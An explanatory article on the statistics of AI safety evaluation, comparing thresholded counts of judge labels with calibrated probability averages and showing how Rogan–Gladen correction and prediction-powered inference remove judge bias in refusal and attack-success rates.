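# Computing AI safety rates from thresholded labels or calibrated probabilities

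## How a safety rate is made from judged responses

A safety rate is the share of AI responses in a stated population that have a given property. For example, the refusal rate is the share that are refusals, and the harmful-output rate is the share that are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often fail to support such claims.

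The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines the "reject rate" as the number of rejected queries divided by the total number of queries. The formula doesn't specify who decides whether a query counts as rejected. A person can decide for a few dozen responses, but Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had 70,080 responses from only four small models. Like many evaluators, Larsen used a judge, which is a classifier or language model that scores or labels each response in a person's place.

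Many judges give each response a numerical score, and an evaluator can turn these scores into a rate in two ways. One is to use a threshold to label each response yes or no, then report the share of yeses. The other is to convert each score into the probability of a yes, then report the average. The two methods can give very different rates for the same responses and judge.

### From prompt to percentage

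Chouldechova and colleagues give "Can you guide me to create a phishing website?" as an example of a harmful prompt. Suppose an evaluator draws this request from a collection of such prompts and sends it to the model, which replies with a few general paragraphs on how fake login pages fool people, adds a warning and supplies no code. The judge takes the request and the reply and returns a score between 0 and 1, here 0.4. The evaluator has set a threshold of 0.5, and scores at or above it become yes labels, so this reply is labeled no. The evaluator labels several hundred other responses the same way, divides the number of yes labels by the total number of responses and publishes the result as a percentage. The phishing reply counts the same in that percentage as a reply that scored 0.

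Before any of this, the evaluator should define the target quantity, which is the exact rate they want to know. The definition needs a population, a criterion and a rule for combining answers.

Evaluators are rarely interested in the test prompts themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and the evaluator wants to estimate the mean over that population. If the prompts represent the population badly, even a flawless judge will not fix the estimate. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. A helpful answer to that request raises the attack success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong.

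The criterion is the rule that determines whether a response is harmful, a refusal, or whatever else is being measured. Chouldechova and colleagues strictly distinguish it from the judge, which is an imperfect stand-in for it. They also point out that a precise criterion may not be a sensible one. For example, if a harmful response were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply that definition without error.

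An evaluator may collect one answer per prompt, or collect many and count the attack as successful if any of them is harmful. This choice can affect the rate more than any other factor. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two attack methods with reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, and found that the first rate came from 392 answers per prompt and the second from one. The two rates estimate different quantities, so the gap between them does not show which attack works better.

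The simplest case, one answer per prompt, is enough to fix the notation. Write $y = 1$ for a response that truly has the property and $y = 0$ for one that does not. The target quantity is then

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[y],$$

the mean of $y$ over the population. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines a model's failure rate in just this way, with $y$ coming from an expensive source such as a human expert and a second, cheaper label coming from the judge. Statisticians call $\theta$ the base rate, and epidemiologists call it the prevalence. "Truly" here means according to people who apply the criterion carefully, which assumes that they agree or have some way of settling disputes.

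After thresholding, two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the judge labels yes, and specificity is the share of true negatives that it labels no. Their sum minus 1 is Youden's $J$, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the extreme case of a judge that labels everything yes. Its sensitivity is 1, its specificity is 0, and it yields a rate of 100% whatever the truth. Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a human-labelled sample, which is a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

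A score of 0.4 need not be a probability. In *ObjexMT* (2025), a study of whether language models can extract the objective behind a multi-turn jailbreak, the judge's score measures similarity between texts. To get yes-or-no labels, the researchers tried every threshold against 300 human-labelled items, chose the one with the best $F_1$, and kept it fixed for all later results. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes labels that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). The chosen threshold was 0.66, with a precision of 0.824 and a recall of 0.970. These figures imply that the judge gave about 118 yes labels on the 300 items for every 100 that people gave, so the threshold that best matched people's labels item by item was not the best one for matching their total.

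### Counting and averaging

Let $s_i$ be the score of response $i$ out of $n$, and $t$ the threshold. The thresholded count is the share of responses labelled yes:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t].$$

Averaging needs one more ingredient. The calibration curve $c$ is the function from judge score to the share of truly positive responses at that score. If 15% of all responses with a score of 0.4 are harmful, then $c(0.4) = 0.15$, and 0.15 is the calibrated probability for each of them. In general, a set of probabilities is calibrated if, among responses given the value $p$, a share $p$ is truly positive. The probability average is the mean of these values:

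$$\hat\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(s_i).$$

Suppose a judge gives ten responses the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Two of them reach 0.5, so counting gives a harmful-output rate of 20%. The scores add up to 3.5, so averaging them without adjusting them gives 35%. The rates differ because counting rounds the two high scores up to 1, which adds 0.3 to the total, and rounds the eight low ones down to 0, which subtracts 1.8.

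The 20% depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 doubles the rate to 40%, and lowering it to 0.3 raises the rate to 60%. Averaging doesn't use a threshold, but it gets its 35% by treating the raw scores as already calibrated ($c(s) = s$). A judge's scores may be far from calibrated.

The scores alone cannot show which of the two figures is right, or whether either is. If people read the ten responses and found four harmful ones, those scored 0.9 and 0.8, one of the pair at 0.4 and one of the pair at 0.3, the true rate would be 40%, and averaging would have come much closer than counting. If they found only two, the response at 0.9 and one at 0.4, the true rate would be 20% and the count would be exactly right. The judge would still have missed one of the two harmful responses (sensitivity 1/2) and flagged one of the eight harmless ones (specificity 7/8), but these errors cancel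 in the count. Ten labels are also too few to show whether the scores are calibrated, because the share of harmful responses among the two scored 0.4 can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, not 0.4.

### The judge's uncertainty and the model's own chance

Two different probabilities attach to the phishing reply, and it is easy to take one for the other.

If 0.4 is a calibrated probability, four in ten of the responses that the judge scores 0.4 are harmful. The number describes the judge's uncertainty about this response. The response itself either meets the criterion or does not, and a careful human reader could determine which.

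The model may give a different reply if it is sent the same prompt again, though, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The model therefore has some chance of giving a harmful response to that prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability and defines it as the probability that an output sampled from a fixed query shows the behaviour in question. Although a single output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the elicitation probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and for many of the paper's queries it was above zero but below 0.01. It would exist even if judges never erred. The model might refuse the phishing request nine times in ten, and the 0.4 for the tenth reply would not measure how often it refuses.

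The two probabilities are easy to confuse because they have the same mean. With one answer per prompt, the model's chance of giving a harmful answer, averaged over the population of prompts, is $\theta$, and so is the calibrated probability that a response is harmful, averaged over the population of responses. The two differ in calculations other than averaging. If a prompt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 392 independent attempts have about a 98% chance of producing at least one, which is how a model that mostly refuses could have the success rate of 0.89. But if a judge gives a single response a 1% probability of being harmful, judging it 392 times does not raise that probability, because the text is the same each time.

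Thresholds also affect elicitation probabilities and judge scores differently. Jones and colleagues define a "behavior frequency", the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some cut-off, to find prompts that routinely bring out a behaviour. Their threshold deliberately changes the quantity being measured. An evaluator who cuts a judge's scores at 0.5 normally still wants the share of harmful responses, and has only rounded each score to 0 or 1.

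To compute error bars, Miller splits each score into a mean for the question and a random part that varies each time the model answers. For yes-or-no scores, the mean is the model's chance of a yes on that question. The resulting formulas estimate how much a rate might change with different questions or answers, but, as Lee and colleagues observe, such frameworks assume the evaluator's labels are correct. A rate with an interval of plus or minus one percentage point can therefore still be ten points off because of the judge's errors.

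Larsen measured variation from both the model and the judge in one experiment. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with varying random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). A judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of prompts. The judge can also cause such changes. At temperature 0, some prompts produced five byte-identical replies, so any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The label changed for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge ran at its default temperature, so its labeling was also somewhat random.

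Those nine cases are a lower bound on the judge's noise for Qwen, since the check works only where all five replies match exactly. They don't measure how often the judge is wrong, because a judge can give the same text the same wrong label every time. Its labels would then be perfectly consistent, but its sensitivity would still be poor, so the human-labelled sample is still needed to measure its errors.

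### The same problem in medicine and machine learning

Estimating a safety rate by counting thresholded labels is like estimating how common a disease is by counting positive screening tests. The judge can mislabel responses, just as the test flags some healthy people and misses some sick ones. A health service may want to know the rate of disease without needing to know who has it. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave the adjustments it needs.

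In machine learning, *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) dealt with estimating how many items are positive, such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month, as opposed to classifying each one. Forman named this task "quantification" and called the obvious method, the thresholded count, "classify and count". This method does well when the two classes hardly overlap, as with news in German and news in English. When they overlap more, it can fail even with a good classifier. One with an $F_1$ of nearly 90% gave consistently wrong totals once the share of positives in the test set differed from the share in training. Forman continued the work in 2008 with positives as rare as 1%, a range that matters for harmful outputs. Official statisticians face the same problem. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, some of them at Statistics Netherlands,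 note that totals from an accurate algorithm are often still biased. According to Lee and colleagues, it remains common practice to report the raw share of yeses from language-model judges.

Averaging probabilities is not always better than counting labels. Forman considered adding up a classifier's probabilities instead of its labels but dismissed the idea as "ill-conceived", because the probabilities depend on the mix of positives and negatives in the data that produced them. Probabilities calibrated on a set in which half the responses are harmful will generally be too high for a set in which one in fifty is. The objection holds when an evaluator carries probabilities over unchanged from one population to another. It does not apply when the human-labelled sample is drawn at random from the population whose rate the evaluator wants, because the mix is the same.

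## Counting responses above a threshold

The true rate of positives in the data, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity together determine how far off the thresholded count will be on average.

### The expected count

Write $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity, and take a population in which a share $\theta$ of the responses is harmful. The judge labels a harmful response yes with probability $Se$. It labels a harmless one yes with probability $1 - Sp$, the false positive rate. Every yes belongs to a response of one kind or the other, so the expected share of yeses is

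$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_{\text{count}}] = \theta \cdot Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $(1 - Sp) + J\theta$, where $J$ is Youden's $J$. This is a straight line that starts at $1 - Sp$ when no response is harmful and ends at $Se$ when all of them are. With a perfect judge, it runs from 0 to 1. The running example in Lee and colleagues is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which on average flags 30% of responses when none are harmful and 90% when all are.

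Subtracting $\theta$ from the expected count leaves the bias:

$$(1-\theta)(1-Sp) - \theta(1-Se).$$

The first term is the share of all responses that the judge wrongly flags, and the second is the share that it wrongly passes. The count is right on average when the two are equal, which happens at exactly one true rate (unless the judge is perfect):

$$\theta^* = \frac{1-Sp}{2-Se-Sp}.$$

For Lee and colleagues' judge, this cancellation point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The count is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. The bias equals $(1-J)(\theta^* - \theta)$, so it grows in proportion to the distance from the cancellation point. The count averages 60% when the true rate is 50%, and 84% when the true rate is 90%. A judge with error rates of 1% and 3% instead of 10% and 30% would have the same cancellation point, but its bias at any other rate would be a tenth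 as large. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) calls the thresholded count "rarely unbiased".

A mediocre judge can still give a perfect count. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that sorts 1,500 items, 1,000 of them positive. It correctly flags 830 of the positives and wrongly flags 170 of the 500 negatives. Its accuracy is only 77%, but it flags exactly 1,000 items because the 170 false positives offset the 170 positives it misses. The errors cancel because the true share of positives, two-thirds, is the classifier's cancellation point. If only 100 of the 1,500 items were positive and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 83 positives and 476 negatives, giving an estimated share of 37% when the true share was 7%.

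The formula holds for any population if $Se$ and $Sp$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity in that population, but the straight line assumes that they stay constant as $\theta$ changes. A new model or a new kind of attack can shift them. The assumption is sometimes good enough. When dos Reis and colleagues used a classifier trained on flight data to count mosquitoes of one species, and varied that species' share, the error grew roughly in line with the formula.

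### When harm is rare

Suppose 0.5% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Of 10,000 responses, 50 are harmful, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 harmless responses, or 199. In total it flags 244 responses, or 2.44%, which is nearly five times the true rate, and 82% of the flagged responses are false alarms.

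Better sensitivity would not help. A judge that caught all 50 harmful responses would give a rate of 2.49%, which is slightly further from the true rate of 0.5%. With a 2% false positive rate, even a model with no harmful responses would get a rate of 2%. For the errors to cancel at a true rate of 0.5%, the judge could flag only about one harmless response in 2,000, a specificity of 99.95%. Checking that a judge is this good would take many thousands of human-labelled harmless responses, since 2,000 of them would produce only one false positive on average.

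However, a low true rate does not guarantee an overcount. Forman points out that a training algorithm that maximises accuracy will favour the negative label when positives are the minority. The resulting classifier assigns the positive label so rarely that it undercounts. Its cancellation point in the formula is below the true rate, even though the true rate is low.

There is some direct evidence that language-model judges produce false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of responses that four open-weight models gave to 100 harmful requests under five kinds of attack. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and people then read 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5. They rated 1,437 harmful, about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Partial compliance with caveats counted as harmful, so the criterion was not especially strict.

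That 22% is the judge's precision, which falls as harm becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, and most attempts fail, so the judge scores many harmless responses and can flag some by mistake. Its precision would probably be higher on a set in which half the responses were harmful. The audit cannot measure the judge's sensitivity, because nobody read the responses that scored 0.5 or less.

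### Moving the threshold

If a judge produces too many false alarms, the natural fix is to raise its threshold. The judge then flags fewer harmless responses but also fewer harmful ones, so specificity goes up and sensitivity goes down. At some threshold, the false alarms and the missed harmful responses may cancel out in the count.

Suppose we raise the threshold for the judge in the rare-harm example, giving it a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.8%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the expected count is now almost exactly right. The table shows the results at other true rates.

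| True rate | Expected count, lower threshold (sensitivity 90%, specificity 98%) | Expected count, higher threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 99.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 0.26% |
| 0.5% | 2.44% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 6.40% | 3.19% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 12.2% |

The higher threshold gives about the right rate for a model that misbehaves once in 200 responses, but a badly wrong rate for one that misbehaves once in five. The lower threshold does well for the second model. An evaluator would already have to know the true rate to choose between them, so Dos Reis and colleagues consider this way of choosing a threshold impractical. Forman also dismisses it, because the mix of classes may be different in the test set.

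Forman's experiments also show that a classifier can miscount even when its training set has the same share of positives as the test set. On test sets in which 20% of items were positive, the thresholded count was most accurate when about 30% of the training items were positive. Adding more training data did not make the count converge on the true count.

Leaving the threshold at 0.5 is no safer, because a score above 0.5 means "more likely harmful than not" only if the scores are calibrated. Wu and Resnick note in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) that researchers often apply a classifier to text unlike the text it was trained on. For example, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and researchers have used it on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. An evaluator has to measure the sensitivity and specificity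 that a threshold of 0.5 gives on such data.

Some judges have no good threshold. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a test of JailJudge, a judge built to recognise successful jailbreaks, at every possible threshold on responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The usual summary of such a test is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and JailJudge's figure ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. When scores carry no information, $J$ is zero at every threshold and the expected fraction counted as harmful is $1 - Sp$, whatever the true rate, so the evaluator could get any rate from 0 to 100% by moving the threshold.

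These results probably understate how well JailJudge would do in ordinary use. The test included only responses that another judge had scored above 0.5, so it left out most plain refusals, which are easy to label. It does suggest that a different threshold would not have improved JailJudge's results on the harder cases, where an evaluator most needs help.

### Why accuracy and F1 do not settle the matter

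Researchers typically validate safety judges by their agreement with human labels. High agreement is reassuring about individual responses, but it leaves the rate open. Accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, whereas the bias of the count depends on the difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, both with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected count is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. The first figure follows from a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the second from 0.76 and 0.84. (What this does to comparisons between models is a larger problem.)

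The rate computed from a judge's labels can be off by as much as $1 - A$, where $A$ is the judge's accuracy. That may be tolerable when the true rate is near 50%, but not when harm is rare. The judge in the rare-harm example is 98% accurate, so its rate can be off by two percentage points, which is four times the true rate of 0.5%. A judge that labelled every response "no" would be 99.5% accurate on the same data and would give a rate of zero.

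$F_1$ ignores the harmless responses that the judge correctly passes, so it doesn't reward a judge for labelling everything harmless. But a high $F_1$ doesn't guarantee a correct rate. The thresholded count divided by the true count equals recall divided by precision, so the count is right only when the two are equal. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) notes that $F_1$ then equals both of them. A judge whose precision and recall are both 0.9 therefore has an $F_1$ of 0.9 and a correct count, but a judge with an $F_1$ of 0.3 can also have a correct count, if both are 0.3. An $F_1$ of 0.9 can also come from a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.82, which makes the count 22% too high, or from the reverse, which makes it 18% too low.

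$F_1$ also changes with the mix of harmful and harmless responses. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% has an $F_1$ of 0.94 on a validation set that is half harmful. With the same error rates, its $F_1$ is 0.31 when only 0.5% of responses are harmful. If an evaluator reported the 0.94 next to the resulting harmful-output rate of 2.44%, readers could not tell that most of the flagged responses were false alarms.

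*A new generic method to improve machine learning applications in official statistics* attributes inaccurate totals from otherwise accurate classifiers to the way classifiers are trained. Training minimises the sum of errors on individual items, but it doesn't require false positives and false negatives to cancel out.

### Why a larger test set does not help

More responses reduce the random variation in a rate estimated by counting but don't change its expected value. In the rare-harm example, 10,000 responses give a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 2.7%, and a million responses narrow it to between 2.41% and 2.47%. Neither interval includes the true rate of 0.5%. The interval from only 100 responses would be wide enough to include it, but would give almost no information about the model.

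Lee and colleagues simulated the effect with their judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. For each of 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, they generated 10,000 test sets of 1,000 responses and computed the usual 95% interval around each thresholded count. These intervals should contain the true rate 95% of the time, but they almost never did, except at a few true rates. At a true rate of 50%, for example, the interval extends about three points either side of a count that is ten points too high on average. A larger test set narrows the interval but doesn't correct the count, so it gives readers more confidence in a wrong number.

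### Where counting is the right method

All these errors concern a hidden fact, whether each response truly meets the criterion. They don't arise when the evaluator wants to know only what the judge decided. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) studies a language model that reads each user's query and returns 1 to block it or 0 to let it pass. If the target quantity is how often this filter blocks queries, its decisions are the events being counted, so they cannot be misclassified. Counting the blocks in a day's traffic gives the exact block rate for that day. Predicting tomorrow's rate from that count would involve ordinary sampling error, but no bias from misclassification.

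Averaging the scores would be the wrong way to measure a filter's block rate. If a filter gives every query a perfectly calibrated score of 0.4 and blocks at 0.5, then 40% of the queries are malicious, which matches the average score, but the block rate is zero.

The count is not an exact measure of whether the filter was right. The guardrail paper's measures, the shares of malicious and benign queries that pass the filter, both require true labels. The same limit applies to attack success rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, saying that one method's attacks "were judged as succeeding more often" than another's describes the outcomes of a particular test, and nobody can dispute that description. Claiming that the method works better requires further evidence.

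Counting can also estimate the rate of a hidden property if the judge is accurate enough. Forman would restrict it to cases where an "extremely accurate" classifier is available. For rare harms, evaluators can check whether the false positive rate is small compared with the rate they expect to find. A false positive rate of 0.1% raises a true rate of 5% to about 5.1%, but it triples a true rate of 0.05% to about 0.15%.

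The method also works with judges that return only a label, without calibrated scores. It is easy to audit because each yes corresponds to a response that someone can read. In the rare-harm example, a person who read all 244 flagged responses would find the 45 harmful ones and could report that at least 0.45% of the responses were harmful. They would not find the five harmful responses that the judge missed, which are among the 9,756 it passed.

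An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct a biased count. Because the expected count is linear in $\theta$, the evaluator can estimate the true rate from the count as long as $J$ is not zero. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, does this for its open-ended tests, on the grounds that a high false positive rate would otherwise make models look more authoritarian than they are.

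## Correcting a thresholded count with human labels

Setting the count equal to its expected value, $(1-Sp) + J\theta$, and solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat\theta_{\text{count}} + Sp - 1}{J}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, and machine learning researchers call it "adjusted classify and count". Subtracting $1 - Sp$ removes the yes labels that the judge would give even if no response were harmful. Dividing by $J$ then rescales the remainder to run from 0 to 1.

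The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a $J$ of 0.6, so a count of 48% becomes (0.48 − 0.30)/0.6, or 30%. A count of 25% becomes −8%, which is impossible, and the code that Lee and colleagues supply clips it to zero. This judge should flag at least 30% of any set of responses on average. A count of 25% could easily be chance with 100 responses, but with 10,000 it is too low to be chance, and the judge's specificity on those responses must be higher than 0.7. The clipped rate is zero in both cases, so evaluators should look at the unclipped figure too.

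$J$ is itself estimated from a human-labelled sample, and dividing by the estimate introduces a small bias. Lee and colleagues consider a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, and a sample with equally many positives and negatives. They find that the corrected rate is less biased than the raw count once the sample has more than about $2q/(2q-1)^2$ labels, which is 3 when $q$ is 0.9 and 30 when it is 0.6. The approximation is unreliable for samples that small, but it suggests that bias is easy to remove, whereas random error is harder to reduce.

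### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

Suppose the judge labels $n$ responses, and people have separately labelled $m_1$ positives and $m_0$ negatives. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $p$ is the count. The term with $n$ is the ordinary sampling error of the count. The other two come from estimating specificity and sensitivity on a limited number of human labels.

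The factor $1/J^2$ comes from the division by $J$. When the true rate rises by one percentage point, the expected count rises by only $J$ points. Dividing by $J$ to recover the true rate therefore multiplies any error in the count by $1/J$, and the variance by $1/J^2$. Errors become about 1.7 times as large when $J$ is 0.6, and five times as large when $J$ is 0.2.

Suppose the example with a count of 48% has 1,000 test responses, 100 labelled positives and 100 labelled negatives. The corrected rate is then 30%, plus or minus 12 percentage points. An unlimited number of test responses would only reduce that margin to 11 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

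Lee and colleagues build their 95% interval from this variance, with a small adjustment borrowed from earlier work on disease prevalence. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the labels used to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count. Without this adjustment, a judge that got 20 out of 20 labelled positives right would have an estimated sensitivity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty. In their simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 labels, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried.

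The interval also depends on how the labels divide between positives and negatives. In the example, about three-quarters of the variance comes from specificity, so it pays to label more negatives. For an accurate judge, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-Sp}{1-Se}}.$$

Here the ratio is 1.9, which divides 200 labels into about 130 negatives and 70 positives and narrows the interval from ±12.0 to ±11.1 points. The formula is only rough here because the example judge isn't very accurate. Minimising the variance directly gives 156 negatives and 44 positives, which narrows the interval to ±10.8 points. When harm is rare, nearly all the labels should go to harmless responses, since the main uncertainty is how often the judge flags them by mistake.

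Nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have read them, so evaluators might use a collection that people have already labelled, or keep labelling until they have enough of each kind. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, say, ten labels of each kind, estimate the error rates, and then fill the two quotas. Evaluators should not choose responses by the judge's label, at least without reweighting. If people read only flagged responses, the judge's estimated sensitivity would be 1, however many harmful responses it had missed.

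### A test on human votes

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often a model wins, which isn't a safety rate, but the statistics are the same. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, predicted the votes for comparisons involving six models. In each of 100 trials, the researchers used a random 10% of the comparisons to estimate the judge's errors and the remaining 90% as the test set.

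The raw count was biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, depending on the model. However, they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The correction can also add more random error than the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues checked how often each method ranked the six models correctly. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the corrected rates gave the right order in 37% of trials and the raw counts in none. With GPT-4.1, the raw counts gave the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected rates in only 46%. The corrected rates did better with GPT-4.1 only when the correction was estimated from human votes on 40% of the comparisons (75% against 61%).

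Epidemiologists have known about this trade-off for some time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected figure. The risk is greatest when the true rate is near the judge's cancellation point, where false positives and false negatives offset each other and the raw count has little bias to remove.

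### Labels from a different population

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate to newer methods because it tolerates one kind of distribution shift. The formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, so the share of positives in the labelled sample can differ from the share in the test set. In their simulation, the true rate was fixed at 50% in the test set and varied from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample, and the corrected rate remained unbiased throughout.

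This holds only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. This defence is weak because the same judge can make more mistakes on long responses or an unfamiliar style, and the two sets may differ in these respects. They list this as a limitation and suggest partly addressing it by estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results. Using one correction for different models relies on the same assumption.

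### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can also correct the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's mean over all the responses. They then add the average gap between the human label and the judge's output on a random labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (y_j - s_j).$$

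Suppose the judge's mean over all responses is 0.24. On the labelled sample, the judge's mean is 0.25 and the mean of the human labels is 0.19. The judge's mean is 0.06 too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all responses is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18.

The judge's output $s$ can be a yes-or-no label or a score, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. If a judge scored every response 0.2 too high, both of its means would rise by 0.2 and the estimate would stay the same. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

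The labelled sample does have to come from the population being measured. The judge's average error depends on the mix of harmful and harmless responses, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay constant. For a judge that gives yes-or-no labels, if the true rate is $\theta$ in the population and $\theta_L$ in the labelled sample, the estimate is on average

$$J\theta + (1-J)\theta_L.$$

In Lee and colleagues' simulation, where $J$ was 0.6 and the true rate was 50%, a labelled sample with 25% positives would give an average estimate of 40%. With a less accurate judge, the average estimate would be even closer to the labelled sample's 25%.

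*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* adds that the judge's outputs must not depend on the labels used to correct them. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with 400 human labels, the judge will probably make smaller errors on those 400 than elsewhere, and the correction will then be too small. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation also assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier human answers. An evaluator who uses those answers to choose which responses people read next needs one of the newer methods designed for that.

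### Choosing how much weight to give the judge

The correction is precise when people and the judge disagree on few responses. Suppose people label 400 responses from the example, and the judge has labelled another 10,000. On the 400, the judge flagged 100 and people found 76 harmful. If the judge made 28 false alarms and missed 4 harmful responses, the corrected estimate is 18%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.8 points. The human labels alone would give 19%, with a wider interval of plus or minus 3.8 points. But 64 false alarms and 40 misses would produce the same totals. The estimate would still be 18%, but its interval would be plus or minus 5.0 points, which is wider than the interval from the human labels alone.

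*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share that people found harmful, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's mean over all the responses and its mean over the labelled ones. A weight of 0 uses only the people's labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The evaluator chooses the weight that minimises the variance, which for yes-or-no labels is

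$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\theta(1-\theta)J}{p(1-p)}.$$

As $J$ approaches zero, so does this weight, and the estimate falls back on the people's labels.

Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimate also has this form, with weight $1/J$, and that only this weight keeps the estimate unbiased when the labelled sample and the test set have different true rates. The table below compares the methods for both versions of the example.

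| Method | Weight, $J$ = 0.86 (28 false alarms, 4 misses) | Estimate | Weight, $J$ = 0.28 (64 false alarms, 40 misses) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels only | 0 | 19.0% ± 3.8 | 0 | 19.0% ± 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 18.0% ± 2.8 | 1 | 18.0% ± 5.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.68 | 18.3% ± 2.5 | 0.22 | 18.8% ± 3.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.16 | 17.8% ± 3.2 | 3.62 | 15.4% ± 15.0 |

With the less accurate judge, the Rogan–Gladen weight amplifies a chance difference of one point between the judge's two means to nearly four points. The evaluator accepts this larger error to avoid relying on the labelled sample's own rate, but gains nothing by doing so if the sample was drawn at random from the right population.

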